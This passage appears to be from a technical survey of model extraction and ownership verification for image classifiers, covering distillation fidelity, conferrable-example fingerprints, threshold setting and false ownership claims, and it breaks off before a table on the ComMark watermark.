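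The queries included none of the triggers, so the surviving watermarks must have affected the source's answers to ordinary pictures. Zhu and colleagues found that making the triggers hard to remove had shifted the decision boundaries around them, so the source also mislabelled ordinary pictures near the triggers. The source with the margin-based watermark correctly classified only 88.5% of its own training pictures, which would give an attacker about 5,800 wrong labels on the standard 50,000 training pictures. The source with MEA-Defender correctly classified 95.3%, which would give about 2,300.

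They then removed every wrongly labelled picture from the queries and repeated the extraction. The margin-based watermark fell from 78.6% to 53.4%, and MEA-Defender fell from 87.8% to 30.4%. These drops are direct evidence that source-specific labels on ordinary pictures can pass on behaviour that appears only on other inputs. Both results were still well above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes, even though the top class was correct for every remaining picture. The rest of the signal probably passed through the soft labels.

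Zhu and colleagues also made a deliberately crude watermark for CIFAR-100 by training the source to label pictures of one class as another. When the source mislabelled the whole class, surrogates gave the wrong label to nearly all of the trigger pictures. Overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, because the class was one of a hundred.

Their own watermark, the fifth, uses generated pictures that clearly belong to a class but fool ordinary classifiers. They trained the source to classify these pictures correctly, so the watermark involves no wrong labels. They also softened the source's probabilities to make it easier to copy. The source classified all its CIFAR-10 training pictures correctly, so querying it with them produced no source-specific top classes, but surrogates still scored 88% on the watermark. They scored 97% when the attacker queried with CIFAR-100 pictures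 instead. The score subtracts a model's accuracy on a control set of similar generated pictures, and CIFAR-10 models without the watermark scored about −1%. Counting wrong labels can therefore seriously underestimate what a surrogate learns when the service returns probabilities.

### How closely surrogates follow their sources

Knowledge distillation is mainly an engineering tool, used for example to compress a large model into one that runs on a phone. Studies of it call the source model the teacher and the surrogate the student. Developers usually have the correct labels as well as the source's answers, and minimise a weighted mixture of two losses,

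$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{truth}} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}.$$

An attacker without correct labels has to set $\alpha = 0$. Stanton and colleagues also set $\alpha = 0$ in their main experiments, so their results are especially relevant to extraction.

In the easiest test, the source was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, with a test accuracy of about 85%. The researchers distilled it into a surrogate network of the same design, using the full set of 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough images, the surrogate agreed with the source on over 99% of test digits. Since the source got about 15% of them wrong, the surrogate must have reproduced nearly all of its mistakes.

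Larger networks were much harder to copy. When a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 was distilled into another ResNet-56, the two agreed on fewer than 80% of test images, even when distillation used extra generated images. When the source was the averaged probabilities of five ResNet-56 networks, the best surrogate reached 86% agreement. On ImageNet, agreement ranged from 85.5% to 88.4%.

To check how much of this agreement was specific to the source, Stanton and colleagues also distilled surrogates from an unrelated source in the same way. These surrogates often agreed with the original source nearly as well as its own surrogates did, so little of the 86% seems to be specific to that source.

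Distillation copies a model imperfectly partly because training doesn't find the best weights. A ResNet-20 surrogate matched its source on only 79% of the distillation images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. The source's own weights would have matched perfectly, but training from a random start didn't find them. When Stanton and colleagues started the surrogate from a mixture of 37.5% source weights and 62.5% random ones, agreement rose to nearly 100%. A mixture with 25% source weights gave no such improvement. Distillation that starts from a stolen copy of the weights may therefore preserve far more of a mark than distillation that starts from random ones, so owners have reason to treat the two as different attacks.

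Another of their experiments bears on the number of source-specific labels. They trained the source on half of the CIFAR-100 training pictures, then distilled one surrogate on that half and another on the half the source wasn't trained on. The second surrogate was less accurate but agreed with the source slightly more often, as one would expect if a source's labels reflect more of its peculiarities on unfamiliar pictures. But unfamiliar data doesn't always help, since adding random noise or pictures of house numbers to the distillation data reduced agreement.

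### Inherited weaknesses and habits

Ojha and colleagues looked for inheritance in more specific behaviour. They compared surrogates with reference models, which had the same design but were trained only on correct labels. In one test, they altered 5,000 ImageNet pictures to fool the source model, a ResNet50, and kept those that succeeded. These pictures fooled a ResNet18 reference model 44.2% of the time and ResNet18 surrogates 48% to 52% of the time, depending on the distillation method. In a similar test with another pair of networks, pictures made to fool an unrelated model fooled surrogates and reference models about equally often. The surrogates' extra weakness therefore came from the source and wasn't a general effect of distillation.

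An increase of four to eight percentage points would make a poor fingerprint on its own, and the test was easier to pass than a match-rate test because any change of prediction counted as fooling the model. But the test used ordinary adversarial examples, not ones selected to transfer to surrogates, and the surrogates had also trained on correct labels, which probably weakened the effect. Two of the three distillation methods needed access to the source's internal layers, so an attacker with black-box access could use only the third, which matches the output probabilities.

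The result was clearer for colour. Ojha and colleagues trained a source model on pictures with randomly altered colours, and it then gave the same answer before and after such a change for 92.5% of test pictures. The figure was 71.3% for a reference model and 82.1% for a surrogate trained to match the source's probabilities, although the surrogate had never seen a recoloured picture during training. Surrogates were much less consistent when their source had not been trained with altered colours.

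The surrogates also inherited the source's behaviour on kinds of picture that neither they nor the source had trained on. A reference model agreed with the source on 12% of pictures reduced to outlines, while some surrogates agreed on 30% or more. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, distillation hardly increased agreement, as Stanton and colleagues had found on CIFAR-100. Ojha and colleagues suggest that agreement had less room to increase there, because even a reference model agreed with the source on at least 75% of the pictures. An owner therefore has reason to look for inherited behaviour on unusual inputs, where independent models disagree more.

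To compare decision boundaries directly, they trained a source model on grey digits, coloured digits and digits pasted onto photographs, then distilled it using only the grey ones. They measured how much two models' class regions overlapped on slices through the space of images, where 1 is complete overlap. For coloured digits, the overlap with the source was 0.42 for a reference model trained on the grey digits and 0.67 for a surrogate trained to match the source's probabilities. Some of that difference must come from the surrogate classifying more coloured digits correctly, so it doesn't measure inherited mistakes alone.

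Inheritance was weaker when the two networks had very different designs. A surrogate built as a convolutional network, the older standard design for image classifiers, inherited little from a transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. Adversarial pictures made for the transformer fooled its surrogates about as often as they fooled the reference models.

Resistance to adversarial examples can also pass to a surrogate, but less reliably. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) reports that a surrogate of a resistant source is harder to fool than a normally trained network. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) notes that distillation can lose this resistance and proposes a training method designed to keep it.

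More recent papers differ on how closely a surrogate's gains from distillation track its agreement with the source. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined surrogates with the same design as their source, trained on reduced amounts of data. Those that agreed more with the source gained more accuracy from distillation, though agreement always fell short of 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between a student language model's agreement with its teacher and its performance. On two sets of arithmetic problems, students that agreed more with their teacher tended to do worse. A language model can evidently gain a lot from its teacher's answers without reproducing them closely.

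## Adversarial examples chosen to pass from a model to its copies

In the distillation studies on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, surrogates agreed with their source on ordinary pictures only slightly more often than unrelated models did. Ordinary adversarial examples also misled surrogates only slightly more often than they misled reference models. But these results are averages over many pictures, and an owner needs only about a hundred that distinguish copies from independent models. Lukas and colleagues search for altered pictures on which nearly every copy repeats the source's mistake and nearly every independent model avoids it. They first posted their paper in December 2019, and the results below come from the final version of January 2021.

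### A score for each altered picture

The owner first trains 18 surrogates on the source model's labels and 18 reference models on the correct labels. These 36 models stand in for the suspect models that the owner may test later.

Suppose the owner alters a picture of a truck so that the source calls it a ship. For a group of models $\mathcal{M}$, an altered picture $x$ and a wrong class $t$, the transfer rate is the share of the group that answers $t$:

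$$\mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{M}, x; t) = \Pr_{M \in \mathcal{M}}\big[M(x) = t\big].$$

Lukas and colleagues combine the transfer rates for the surrogates $\mathcal{S}$ and the reference models $\mathcal{R}$ into one conferrability score:

$$\mathrm{Confer}(x; t) = \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x; t)\,\big(1 - \mathrm{Transfer}(\mathcal{R}, x; t)\big).$$

If all 18 surrogates classify a picture as "ship" and 9 of the 18 reference models do too, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. If all 36 models classify it as "ship", the score is 0. Such a picture is ideal for an attacker who wants to fool as many classifiers as possible, but an owner can't use it to detect copying. A picture that fools only the source also scores 0, because no surrogate makes the same mistake. Most of IPGuard's points near the decision boundary are of this kind when the copy has been retrained.

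A reference model that calls the altered truck an automobile is wrong, but it doesn't lower the score for "ship".

### The search

Few pictures score high by chance, so the owner has to make ones that do. The owner adds an alteration $\delta$ to an ordinary picture $x_0$ to get $x' = x_0 + \delta$, changing no pixel value by more than a limit $\epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a limit of 0.025 is about 6 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and 0.15 is about 38.

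The score can't guide the search. It counts top classes, and a tiny change to the pixels usually leaves all 36 unchanged, so the owner can't tell which direction to move in. Lukas and colleagues therefore use the models' probabilities, which do change. They join the practice models into an ensemble, a single large model that passes each picture to all of its members. For every class, the ensemble averages the surrogates' and the reference models' probabilities separately, then multiplies the first average by one minus the second.

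With invented numbers for an altered truck and only three classes, the calculation looks like this:

| Class | Surrogates' average | Reference models' average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 |
| Automobile | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 |
| Ship | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 |

"Ship" is far ahead, so the search continues in the direction that raises the surrogates' confidence in "ship" and lowers the reference models' confidence in it. At each step, each practice model's output has a 30% chance of being left out of the average. This technique, called dropout, makes the search less likely to find an alteration that works only on one exact combination of models.

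The search lowers a loss with three terms. Write $E_t$ for the ensemble's score for class $t$, $F$ for the source model, $\mathrm{Surr}$ for the surrogates' average and $H$ for the cross-entropy, which is small when two sets of probabilities agree. Then

$$L = \alpha\, H\big(1, \max_t E_t(x')\big) \;-\; \beta\, H\big(F(x_0), F(x')\big) \;+\; \gamma\, H\big(F(x'), \mathrm{Surr}(x')\big),$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

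The first term shrinks as the highest class score in the ensemble rises towards 1. By itself, this term would allow the highest-scoring class to be the correct one, which would happen if the surrogates still classified the picture as a truck but the reference models no longer did. The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the source's output for the altered picture moves away from its output for the original. This pushes the search towards pictures that the source misclassifies.

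The third term keeps the source's predictions in agreement with those of its surrogates. This is needed because the ensemble contains only practice models, while the recorded answer comes from the source. If 18 surrogates predicted "ship" and the source predicted "frog", the owner would record "frog", and a copy that predicted "ship" like the surrogates would not match.

When the search ends, the owner calculates each picture's conferrability score on the practice models and keeps only the pictures that score at least 0.95. With 18 surrogates and 18 reference models, a picture passes only if every surrogate gives the recorded wrong answer and no reference model does. A single exception in either group lowers one factor of the score to 17/18, or 0.944, which is below the threshold.

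The owner then asks the source for its answers to the surviving pictures and stores the pictures and answers together as the fingerprint.

### Scores on models the owner has not trained

The finished fingerprint separates copies from independent models perfectly on the practice models, because the owner selected it to do so. Its value depends on how well it separates new models, which Lukas and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 for several limits on how much the inputs could be altered.

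At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the smallest of these, new surrogates gave the recorded answer 85% of the time on average and new reference models 42%. The score was therefore

$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.42) \approx 0.49.$$

At $\epsilon = 0.15$, the averages were 98% and 75%, which gives

$$0.98 \times (1 - 0.75) \approx 0.24.$$

Both are far below 0.95. Part of the drop comes from selection, since if the owner tries enough pictures, some will pass the filter by luck and then do worse on other models. But luck can't explain much of the drop, because if each reference model independently had a 42% chance of matching on a given picture, only about one picture in 18,000 would get past all 18. The search has mostly fitted the alterations to the weights of these particular reference models. Another honest model, trained from a different random start, has slightly different weaknesses that the search couldn't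 take into account.

More practice models should narrow this difference, since an alteration that avoids the shared weaknesses of 100 reference models can depend less on the quirks of any one. Each added model requires the owner to do another training run.

A larger alteration makes copies more likely to repeat the source's mistake, but it does the same to classifiers that were not copied from it. Yang and colleagues describe this conflict between robustness and uniqueness. From the smaller limit to the larger, the surrogates' factor in the score rises by about 15%, from 0.85 to 0.98, while the reference models' factor falls by more than half, from 0.58 to 0.25.

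An owner can't choose a limit from the score alone. The two groups are 43 points apart on average at 0.01 and 23 points apart at 0.15, which favours the smaller alteration. But if a surrogate matches on 98% of the fingerprint, an attacker has to reduce the match much further to bring it below a given threshold, which favours the larger one. The choice ultimately depends on how widely individual models vary around these averages, which a score calculated from averages can't show.

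### One verification

With an intermediate limit of 0.025 and the loss weights they chose, Lukas and colleagues got an average score of 0.40 and set the verification threshold at 75%.

The company from the earlier example makes a fingerprint of 100 pictures and sends them to the rival's service. Suppose the service gives the recorded answer on 83 of them. The 83% match rate is above the 75% threshold, so the company declares the rival's classifier a surrogate. It would not do so with only 71 matches.

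An average score of 0.40 means that reference models match on at most 60% of the pictures on average, because surrogates can't match on more than 100%. An honest model with a 60% chance of matching on each picture would match on at least 75 of 100 only about once in 800 tests. A copy with an 80% chance would fall short of 75 about 9% of the time. These figures assume the pictures are independent, which they aren't quite, because an honest model may share a weakness that affects twenty of them.

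The company could reduce this kind of error by sending 1,000 pictures instead of 100. But if a model that isn't a copy has a true match rate of 78%, perhaps because its design resembles the source's, more pictures would only make the company more confident in a false accusation.

### Extraction on CIFAR-10

Lukas and colleagues tested the fingerprint on ten surrogates and reference models that were not used to make it. Their fingerprint's AUC was 1.0, and IPGuard's was 0.63. The fingerprint also survived when they retrained copies with architectures different from the source model's.

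These tests counted a surrogate as useful only if it reached 85.55% accuracy, 3.75 percentage points below the source's 89.3%. This threshold affects the results because a badly trained copy hasn't learned the source's answers well, which tends to lower both its accuracy and its match rate.

The owner's 18 practice surrogates all came from the simplest attack, retraining on the source's labels. The pictures chosen on them also worked on surrogates made with the soft-label attack of Jagielski and colleagues and the iterative attack of Papernot and colleagues, which was not guaranteed. All three attacks train a new model on the source's answers, and this seems to matter more than how the attacker obtains the queries, at least when the attacker's pictures resemble the owner's.

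With only ten test models, an AUC of 1.0 is good evidence that the two groups differ greatly, but weak evidence that false accusations are rare, the question that would matter most to a court or an arbitrator. Even if one in four uncopied classifiers matched often enough to be flagged as copies, a test of ten uncopied classifiers would flag none of them about 6% of the time.

### A hundred classes

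The experiment on ImageNet32 used pictures from 100 classes, a larger alteration ($\epsilon = 0.15$) and practice models of mixed architectures, 14 surrogates and 15 reference models. The source was a ResNet20. Lukas and colleagues report these match rates, among others:

| Suspect model | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Surrogate, retrained, ResNet20 | 97% |
| Surrogate, retrained, VGG19 | 76% |
| Surrogates, retrained, full range of designs | 76–99% |
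| Surrogate, soft-label extraction | 98% |
| Surrogate, iterative extraction | 90% |
| Reference model, VGG19 | 34% |
| Reference model, MobileNetV2 | 61% |
| Reference models, full range of designs | 34–61% |

The copy trained on soft labels matched the source model's fingerprint about as closely as the best retrained copies did. The copy made by iterative extraction matched it somewhat less closely, at 90%, but still scored 29 percentage points above the highest-scoring reference model.

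Copying raised the VGG19's match rate by 42 points, but this fingerprint's adversarial examples seem to fool a VGG19 less easily than other models, regardless of who trained it or on what labels. So VGG19 copies are the hardest to detect, though independently trained ones are also the least likely to be wrongly flagged as copies.

None of the reference models matched on more than 61% of the fingerprint here, which is much better than the 75% they matched on CIFAR-10 at the same limit. The larger number of classes probably explains much of the difference. On CIFAR-10, a model can mistake an altered truck for only nine other classes, and only automobile, ship and airplane are at all like a truck. With a hundred classes, two independent models that both make a mistake are less likely to make the same one.

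The reference models still matched on far more of the fingerprint than the 1% or so expected from guessing among a hundred classes. Independent classifiers learn from similar pictures and rely on similar cues, so an alteration that imitates the cues for "ship" will fool many of them. The owner's search removes the pictures that fool the 15 or 18 reference models, but it can't remove a weakness that most such classifiers share.

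### A second group's measurements

Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, tested the same fingerprint as a baseline for their own method. On CIFAR-10, they found an AUC of 0.83 for copies made from hard labels and 0.90 for copies made from soft labels, lower than the 1.0 that Lukas and colleagues had found.

They split the training images in half, one half for the owner and one for the attacker. They then trained 20 copies and 20 honest models, five of each in each of four architecture families (VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet), which gives 400 possible pairs of a copy and an honest model. An AUC of 0.83 means that the honest model had the higher match rate in the equivalent of 68 of those pairs, so no threshold could separate the copies from the honest models without error.

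IPGuard did better in Guan and colleagues' test than in the earlier one, with an AUC of 0.81 for both kinds of copy. For hard labels, the advantage of conferrable examples over IPGuard shrank from 0.37 to 0.02. Guan and colleagues also found that the match rates of both fingerprints varied widely between architectures. They suggest that some architectures resist adversarial examples better than others, so a copy with a resistant architecture can match less often than an independently trained model with a vulnerable one. The VGG19 results on ImageNet32 fit that explanation.

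The quality of the copies may explain part of the disagreement. Their source was 87.3% accurate, so a limit 3.75 points lower would be 83.55%. Of the hard-label copies, only the VGGs met that limit, averaging 86.2%, while the other three families averaged between 80.9% and 83.0%. Lukas and colleagues would have dismissed most of these copies as failed extractions. But quality can't explain all of the disagreement, because the soft-label copies averaged between 83.8% and 86.8%, all above the limit, and their AUC was still only 0.90.

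Baselines also often do worse than they did for their inventors, who had the most reason to find good settings for them. The fingerprint of conferrable examples has several settings, including the size of the alteration, the weights in the loss and the mix of practice models, and a poor choice of any one could lower the AUC.

Guan and colleagues also used 100 classes from Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. The fingerprint again had an AUC of 1.00 for both kinds of copy, and IPGuard had 0.97. Both groups got clean separation with 100 classes, but their results for ten classes disagree. An owner whose classifier has only a few classes has more reason to worry about making false accusations.

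### Where to put the threshold

The owner can't use the practice models to set a threshold. By construction, the surrogates match on 100% of the fingerprint and the reference models on 0%, so any threshold between the two would separate them equally well. An owner who chose 50% would accuse many honest models if the alteration limit was 0.15, because honest models then match on 75% of the fingerprint on average. The owner has to train more models of both kinds and set the threshold from their match rates.

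Lukas and colleagues measured further models and set a different threshold for each alteration limit, but they chose these thresholds after seeing how the surrogates and reference models had scored. A threshold placed between two groups of scores will separate those groups, so the fair test is how well it sorts a third set of models not used to set it.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, describe three ways to set the threshold. They assume that the judge hearing the owner's claim has trained some independent models and some extracted ones. The judge can use the highest match rate among the independent models, the lowest among the extracted ones, or the average over both groups.

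For ImageNet32, the first rule gives a threshold of 61% and the second gives 76%. The first would catch weak copies but would also flag an honest model only slightly more similar to the source than the MobileNetV2 was. The second protects honest developers better but would miss a copy slightly less similar to the source than the VGG19 was. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice. For CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of models in each group, the average would be about 64% at an alteration limit of 0.01 and about 87% at 0.15, so a threshold can't be interpreted without the settings that produced the fingerprint.

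Liu and colleagues also insist that the judge set one threshold for all claims before receiving any, which would stop an owner from changing it after seeing the suspect model's result. To set it, the judge has to train a source model, make a fingerprint for it, and measure how copies and independent models score. This assumes that the judge's source model behaves like the claimant's, which is reasonable for two ResNets trained on the same small images but much less certain for commercial models whose training data is secret.

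### Owners who cheat

All of this assumes that the owner wants to avoid accusing honest developers. An owner who wants to accuse them can leave out the step that steers pictures away from the reference models. This produces ordinary transferable adversarial examples, which look like a fingerprint and match nearly everyone's models. Lukas and colleagues had already seen this in their early experiments, though they weren't trying to produce false matches.

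Liu and colleagues tried making false ownership claims against five ownership tests, including the one by Lukas and colleagues. To make this harder, they required the accuser to publish a dated cryptographic commitment before the suspect's model existed. A commitment is a short code computed from the model and the fingerprint that can later be used to prove neither has changed. The accuser therefore knew nothing about the suspect's weights or settings and had only data of the same kind. They report that the false claims succeeded against all five tests in realistic configurations, and that one of the falsely claimed models was behind Amazon's image-recognition service, Rekognition.

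*FIT-Print* (2025) reports that even the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest and simplest ways to make adversarial examples, was enough to make false claims against some independent models. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction increases the model's error.

These results bear more on whether the evidence can be trusted than on whether the fingerprint survives. A properly made fingerprint can survive extraction even if a fraudulent one would match every model. But a judge who sees only 100 pictures and a match rate of 90% can't tell which kind it is. The judge would need to test the pictures on independently trained models, preferably of several designs, and compare the rates. A properly made fingerprint would match the suspect far more often than it matches those models.

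### The cost of the practice models

In Guan and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, training the surrogates and making a fingerprint from conferrable examples took 25,537 seconds, a little over seven hours. IPGuard, which needs only the source model, took 456 seconds. A company with a model to protect could easily spare seven hours of computing, but that figure is for a classifier of very small images.

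If each training run for a larger model cost $10,000, training 36 practice models would cost $360,000, not counting the extra models needed to set a threshold. The owner could save money by using smaller practice models, though the fingerprint might then work less well on large suspect models. The reference models don't depend on the source, so an owner who releases a new version every few months could keep them and retrain only the surrogates. The owner would still need to search for a new fingerprint each time.

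Neither Lukas and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues tested conferrable examples on a classifier of full-size photographs. Larger pictures have more pixels for an owner to alter, which should make it easier to find an alteration that meets all the conditions on the practice models. The extra pixels would also give the search more ways to fit the peculiarities of those models, so scores on new models might fall further.

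## How the attacker's choice of data affects removal

An attacker who wants to copy a classifier has to choose which images to send it, and usually can't get the owner's images. This might weaken the fingerprint, because a surrogate trained on other images tends to be a worse copy and so should repeat fewer of the source model's mistakes.

Lukas and colleagues found the opposite in the final version of their paper. Surrogates trained by querying a CIFAR-10 classifier with CINIC-10 pictures were less accurate than those trained using CIFAR-10 itself, but they matched more of the fingerprint. The researchers concluded that a fingerprint becomes harder to remove as the attacker's data becomes less similar to the owner's. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one comparison between two overlapping datasets.

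### From the owner's pictures to unrelated ones

Lukas and colleagues retrained surrogates on the owner's dataset, CIFAR-10. The fingerprint survived in these surrogates, which reached 89.22% accuracy, almost the same as the source model's 89.3%.

In the early version of the paper, the owner and the attacker had separate sets of pictures from CINIC-10. Surrogates of six designs matched on 91% to 99% of the fingerprint, while reference models trained on the attacker's pictures with correct labels matched on 30% to 68%. Fresh pictures of the same kind didn't help the attacker remove the fingerprint.

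The early results don't show whether fresh pictures raised the match rate, because the only surrogates trained on the owner's pictures were the practice models, whose match rate is 100% by construction. The percentages also can't be compared directly with those in the final version, because Lukas and colleagues had used an earlier search algorithm and a source model that was only 77% accurate.

The final version of the paper by Lukas and colleagues compares the two kinds of data directly. The attacker queried a CIFAR-10 source model with either CIFAR-10 or CINIC-10, which would count as problem-domain data in the survey by Oliynyk and colleagues. The CINIC-10 surrogates reached 87.06% accuracy, about two percentage points lower than the CIFAR-10 surrogates, and had a higher average match rate. The match rates are plotted without exact values, so the direction of the difference is clearer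 than its size.

To test extraction with pictures from another domain, the researchers used Knockoff Nets. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 84.55% accuracy, one percentage point below the 85.55% they required of a useful copy, so they counted the extraction as a failure. A rival might still be able to sell this copy, so it matters whether the fingerprint survives in it.

Results on other datasets suggest that it would. On the hundred ImageNet32 classes, the Knockoff surrogate matched on 98% of the fingerprint, with an accuracy of only 47.4%. In the early version, surrogates of the same design trained on pictures of the owner's classes matched on 96% to 98%, with about 53% accuracy. The Knockoff attacker's pictures came from a different distribution, with nine times as many classes as the source model had, and they lowered the surrogate's accuracy without lowering its fingerprint match.

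### Changes in surrogates and in reference models

Reference models, which are not copies, matched less of the fingerprint when trained on CINIC with correct labels than when trained on CIFAR-10. This drop and the rise in the surrogates' match rate both widen the gap between surrogates and reference models, but only the rise makes removal harder.

Write $s$ for a surrogate's match rate, $r$ for a reference model's, and $\theta$ for the verification threshold. An attacker has to lower the surrogate's match rate by more than

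$$s - \theta,$$

while an honest developer is protected by the distance

$$\theta - r.$$

If $s$ rises and $\theta$ stays the same, the attacker must lower $s$ by more to get below the threshold. If only $r$ falls, the attacker's task is unchanged, but honest developers are safer from false accusations. The owner could use that added safety margin to lower $\theta$, which would make the fingerprint harder to remove.

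Lowering the threshold safely requires some knowledge of the suspect's training data. If the rival claims that it trained its classifier from scratch on its own data, a judge could ask for that data, train reference models on it, and set a threshold from their match rates. Without that evidence, the owner has to allow for the higher match rate of an honest developer's model trained on data like the owner's.

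In the early version, Lukas and colleagues note that some matching may be unavoidable when a reference model has the same architecture, training objective, optimiser and data distribution as the source. Changing the data removes one of these similarities, so reference models match less. This drop has nothing to do with copying, so it isn't evidence that surrogates inherit more.

The AUC depends on both the surrogates and the reference models. If it rises when the suspect models' data changes, the surrogates may have become harder to disguise, or the reference models may have become less similar to the source.

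### Testing the label explanation

The higher match rate among CINIC surrogates fits the explanation that a fingerprint passes through source-specific labels, because a CIFAR-10 classifier should make more mistakes on CINIC's ImageNet pictures than on pictures like those it was trained on. Applying this explanation to CINIC is an inference that the comparison of match rates did not test.

The experiments with correct labels test whether the match rate depends on the source's labels at all. In the early version, Lukas and colleagues replaced between 5% and 40% of the source's labels with correct ones before training a ResNet20 surrogate. Their results include these:

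| Share of correct labels | CINIC-10 accuracy | CINIC-10 match rate | ImageNet32 accuracy | ImageNet32 match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3% | 97% | 54.3% | 97% |
| 10% | 74.8% | 100% | 52.8% | 89% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 98% | 54.5% | 93% |
| 30% | 75.2% | 95% | 54.7% | 90% |
| 40% | 75.9% | 87% | 54.3% | 83% |

The match rate falls slowly and unevenly as the share of correct labels grows. On CINIC, it hardly changes until the share reaches 40%. Retrained ResNet20 surrogates with no correct labels had match rates of 91% to 94%, and seven of the eight surrogates with some correct labels had higher rates. Correct labels are unlikely to have made those seven more like the source, so differences of a few points between training runs probably mean little.

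On CINIC, the surrogate with 40% correct labels was the most accurate of the eight and had the lowest match rate. It matched less often because fewer of its labels came from the source. This contradicts the early version, which attributes every reduction in match rate to lower surrogate accuracy.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how strong the effect is. Suppose the match rate moved in a straight line from that of an ordinary CINIC surrogate, about 92.5%, to that of a reference model of the same design, about 48%. With 40% correct labels, it would be

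$$0.6 \times 92.5\% + 0.4 \times 48\% \approx 75\%.$$

The measured rate was 87%. The same calculation for ImageNet32 gives about 77%, but the measured rate was 83%. Replacing 40% of the labels therefore removed less than 40% of the difference between a copy and an independent model.

This makes sense because most of the replacements leave the top class unchanged. The CINIC source was right about 77% of the time, so correcting 40% of its labels would change the top class for only about 9% of the pictures. About 14% of the attacker's 95,000 pictures, or more than 13,000, would still have a wrong label from the source. This may help explain why correct labels for half the pictures didn't remove the fingerprint in the final version.

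The number of wrong labels doesn't fully explain the results, though. The ImageNet32 source was 55.7% accurate, so it would have mislabelled nearly twice as many pictures per thousand as the CINIC source. If only that number mattered, its fingerprint should have withstood correct labels better, but the match rate on ImageNet32 fell sooner. The ImageNet32 attacker had fewer pictures of each class, about 640 compared with 9,500, which may have made the surrogates less stable.

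Another experiment in the early version makes the source's labels less informative without correcting them. If $q$ is the source's list of probabilities for a picture and $u$ is a list of random numbers, the surrogate trains on

$$\tilde q = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,u.$$

On ImageNet32, a noise weight of $\lambda = 0.2$ produced a surrogate with 46.7% accuracy and a match rate of 64%. The match rate was below the 70% threshold used in the early version, so the noise had removed the fingerprint, but it had also lowered accuracy by nine points. Lukas and colleagues didn't count this as a successful removal because they allowed a loss of at most five points.

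The Knockoff surrogate was about equally poor, with 47.4% accuracy, but its match rate was 98%. The difference is in the labels. The Knockoff surrogate learned from the source's intact answers to unfamiliar pictures, while noise had partly overwritten the source's answers in the other surrogate's training set. This comparison is better evidence for the label explanation than the CINIC one, because the two surrogates have similar accuracy but very different match rates.

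In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) stole CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only hard labels, and found that surrogates reproduce a source's correct answers much better than its wrong ones. This seems at first to contradict the explanation, since wrong answers that transfer poorly may seem an unlikely way for a fingerprint to survive.

However, a surrogate needs to copy the source's mistakes only more often than a reference model makes the same ones. Let $a$ be the source's accuracy, and let $p_c$ and $p_w$ be the shares of its correct and wrong answers that the surrogate reproduces. Then

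$$\text{fidelity} = a\,p_c + (1-a)\,p_w.$$

The three sources in these experiments ranged in accuracy from 91.76% to 97.14%. Suppose a surrogate copies 95% of its source's correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its fidelity would be 90.5% to the least accurate source and 93.4% to the most accurate, but it would repeat the least accurate source's mistakes on 3.3% of test pictures and the most accurate source's on only 1.1%.

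A more accurate source model can have surrogates that agree with it more overall but share fewer of its mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues find that better source models allow higher-fidelity copies.

### Other possible reasons for the CINIC result

CINIC contains all of CIFAR-10, so the comparison mainly shows what happens when an attacker adds different pictures to the owner's kind of data, not what happens when the attacker replaces that data. CINIC is also larger, and an attacker who gets more answers from the source model may copy it more closely for that reason alone.

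The early version's ensemble attack gives some indication of whether the amount of data matters. The attacker divided the pictures among three surrogates, without overlap, and averaged their answers. On CINIC, each surrogate had only about 3,200 pictures per class, fewer than the 5,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, but the ensemble still matched on 97% of the fingerprint. On ImageNet32, each surrogate had only about 210 pictures per class, and the ensemble matched on 80%, compared with at least 96% for single surrogates of the same design.

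A shortage of pictures may therefore lower the match rate, but CIFAR-10 doesn't seem small enough for this to matter much. The evidence is indirect, because averaging three models could change the match rate and the CINIC experiment used a different source. A better test would compare two sets of the same size, one entirely from CIFAR-10 and the other entirely from the ImageNet part of CINIC.

Lukas and colleagues repeated their experiments only three times. Even if all three CINIC surrogates had matched more often than all three CIFAR-10 surrogates, chance alone would produce that ordering one time in 20. An owner also has to judge individual suspects, and averages from three runs give little information about how often an individual CINIC surrogate would match less often than a CIFAR-10 surrogate.

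The CINIC surrogates matched the fingerprint more often than the CIFAR-10 surrogates, and overfitting to the practice models can't explain the difference. The owner chose pictures that transferred to practice surrogates trained on the owner's CIFAR-10 data, so any overfitting should have favoured other CIFAR-10 surrogates over CINIC ones.

This finding might still be specific to conferrable examples. A fingerprint that depended on small margins at the decision boundary could behave differently if the attacker's images shifted that boundary in the surrogate.

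### Planted marks under a change of data

Experiments with watermarks cover a wider range of attacker data. *ComMark* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) plants a watermark in a classifier by compressing some of the training pictures, much as JPEG does, and labeling them all with the same class. The compression removes fine detail, which a viewer hardly notices, and the classifier learns to return that class for pictures that have lost detail in this way.

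They used Knockoff Nets to copy CIFAR-10 classifiers carrying ComMark or one of six other watermarks. The queries came from CIFAR-10, from CIFAR-100 (which has different classes), from German traffic signs, or from photographs of faces. The table gives the share of watermark inputs that produced the planted answer for four of the seven, with the copy's accuracy in brackets:

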